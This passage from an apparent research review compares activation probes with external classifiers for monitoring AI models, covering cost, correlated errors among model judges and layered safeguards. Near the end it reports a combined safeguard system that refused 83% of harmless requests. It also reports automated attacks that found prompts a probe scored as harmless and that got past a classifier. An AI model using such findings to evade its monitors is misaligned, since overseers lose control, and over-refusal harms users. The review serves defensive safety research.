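| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

Flash and Pro had the lowest weighted errors in Kramár and colleagues' own results, although the paper describes one of its probes as better than all the language models. The selected probe had a slightly higher error at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. A combination that used Flash on about 8% of prompts had a lower error than Flash alone, but the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped.

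The simple probe averaged over all the tokens, so it missed nearly every attack hidden in a long prompt. The selected probe averages over short windows and takes the highest result, and it missed only 3% of these attacks after training only on short prompts. Both probes read the same layer of the same model, so the difference came from how they used the features. Training on long prompts also solved the problem for another design, but took 22 times as much compute.

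External monitors do better when they train on the same examples as the probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes and monitors to recognize conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The probes read one layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while the fine-tuned monitors were complete models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC was comparable to that of the monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best of all the language-model monitors, fine-tuned or only given instructions, caught 55%.

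The probes took about a million times less compute to run. Adding as few as 32 labeled examples from the setting where they would operate improved them significantly. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe and a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model together could outperform either one alone, even though the small model was worse than the probe. A weak external monitor can therefore be worth adding if its mistakes are different enough from the probe's.

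*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes outperformed much larger language models on a standard safety dataset. But the language models hadn't been trained on that kind of data, and the researchers had done little to tune their instructions, so the result doesn't show that reading activations is better than reading text.

### What the original activations add

If a model runs without hidden randomness, anyone with its weights and the text can recompute its hidden states. An external monitor that reads the whole exchange therefore doesn't necessarily lack information, but it may lack the computation needed to extract it. This matters most when the label depends on the particular model, as when predicting that model's errors. It matters less for detecting harmful requests, because harmfulness can usually be judged from the text.

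*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a matched experiment. Models judged who was at fault in personal disputes, from prompts that included a hint from the user. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. It was a LoRA correction to the main model's weights that switched on only after the exchange had ended, so it could read the stored activations without changing them.

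The researchers then trained identical monitors on activations from altered versions of the same exchanges. One version added a standing instruction, another put the whole conversation into a single message, and a third paraphrased the prompt. The labels always described what happened in the original exchange. The table gives AUROC for each model. The last row replaces the trained monitor with a measure of how strongly the model had preferred its answer to the alternative.

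| What the monitor reads | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same conversation, added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased prompt | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Strength of the original preference | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

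The original activations always performed best, but they beat the strongest altered version by at most 0.014. The advantage was often larger for exchanges where paraphrasing the prompt would have changed the label. On these, the strength of the model's preference was much less predictive, with AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the others. Oldfield and colleagues also found an advantage when the monitor had to predict the effect of a hint that the model had not yet received.

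For this task, reusing the original activations avoids recomputing them and slightly improves accuracy. But every monitor in the experiment used the main model's weights, so the result doesn't show that a monitor built on a different model would do as well. The experiment was also limited to questions with two possible answers, which the models answered without written reasoning.

### Which comparisons are fair

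| Comparison | Same training data? | Same model size? | Same cost to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues: one retrained layer and smaller classifiers | Yes | No | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues: one retrained layer and a fully retrained model | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*: probe and external classifiers | Same source, but the probe used a quarter as much | No | No |
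| Kramár and colleagues: probes and prompted Flash | No | Yes | No |
| McKenzie and colleagues: probes and fine-tuned monitors | Yes | No | No |
| Oldfield and colleagues: original and altered activations | Yes, apart from the alterations | Yes | Yes, apart from computing the activations again |

Only the last comparison comes close to holding all three equal, and it compares two sets of activations from one model rather than two different networks. Unequal compute is less of a problem when the monitor that uses less performs at least as well. Cunningham and colleagues' retrained layer matched a classifier that used about six times as much compute by an illustrative estimate, so the difference strengthens the case for sharing.

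No comparison in the table includes a harm classifier trained jointly with the main task. The closest evidence on joint training is that RLCR outperformed separate classifiers of the same size. That comparison concerned confidence in answers rather than harm, and RLCR's advantage depended partly on the written analysis.

For harm classification on a limited budget, the evidence favors a separately trained probe on shared features, with an external classifier for uncertain cases. The developer then has to check the probe after every update to the main model, because a fixed probe can lose recall. This loss is hard to make up, since the external classifier only receives the requests that the probe sends it. Suppose the probe sends on 95% of harmful requests and the external classifier catches 95% of those, for a total of about 90%. If an update reduces the probe's share to 80%, even a perfect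 external classifier can't catch more than 80%. Sending a random sample of all traffic to the external classifier would help the developer notice the problem.

### How independent a second network is

An external monitor is most useful when it is right about the cases that the main model gets wrong. Separate weights don't guarantee this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On another set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

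Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A stronger monitor may therefore be more accurate overall than a weak one but more likely to repeat the mistakes of the model it checks.

Shared mistakes are a particular problem for an error predictor. Suppose an assistant gives 100 wrong answers, and a monitor answering the same questions is also wrong on 50 of them. If the monitor picks the assistant's wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it approves 30 errors. If it instead picked at random among three wrong options, it would approve about 17.

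*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The paper also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

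Adding more monitors helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, two judges are equivalent to 1.44 votes, and adding more judges can never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

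Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% on the first dataset, even allowing for some questions being harder than others. The correct answer in that dataset was the majority choice of 100 people, and the sample was chosen to include many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

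The pattern also appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

These studies tested general models on questions with fixed answers, and a classifier trained specifically to detect harm may make different mistakes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the Haiku classifier worked better when paired with the probe on the main model than with a second external network. A monitor's inputs and how it uses them can matter as much as whether it has its own weights.

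### When several safeguards fail together

Correlation also determines how much protection two safeguards give together. If they let through shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful requests, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of the cases they should catch. If their failures are independent, only 1% of those cases get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.4, 4.6% do, which is still less than half of what either monitor misses alone.

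In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) looked for such differences among seven safeguards around an older chat model, Vicuna-7B. The safeguards included two probes, a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier and several simpler filters. The researchers ran an automated attack against each safeguard and recorded which of 100 harmful requests succeeded. For comparison, they attacked the unprotected model three times, and the successes in any two of these runs had a correlation of about 0.62.

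No pair of safeguards could be distinguished from that baseline, partly because some requests are easier to get answered whatever the safeguard. These differences between requests explained 71% of the association among pairs that excluded the separate classifier. The correlations can't be put directly into the formula above because they describe which requests succeeded when the attack adapted to each safeguard, not whether the same prompt would get past both.

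In this test, the separate classifier reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while neither probe made a clear difference. One probe had separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, but the attack found prompts that the probe scored as harmless. This is a counterexample to Anthropic's view that internal features are harder to manipulate than outputs, at least for a simple probe on a weak model. The comparison isn't a fair test of separate networks in general, because the classifier was much larger than the probes and had its own training data. A second kind of attack got past the classifier 19% of the time.

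Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked all the safeguards together. Wherever the data allowed a comparison, more attacks succeeded than predicted from the safeguards' separate results. The combined system also refused 83% of the harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60%.
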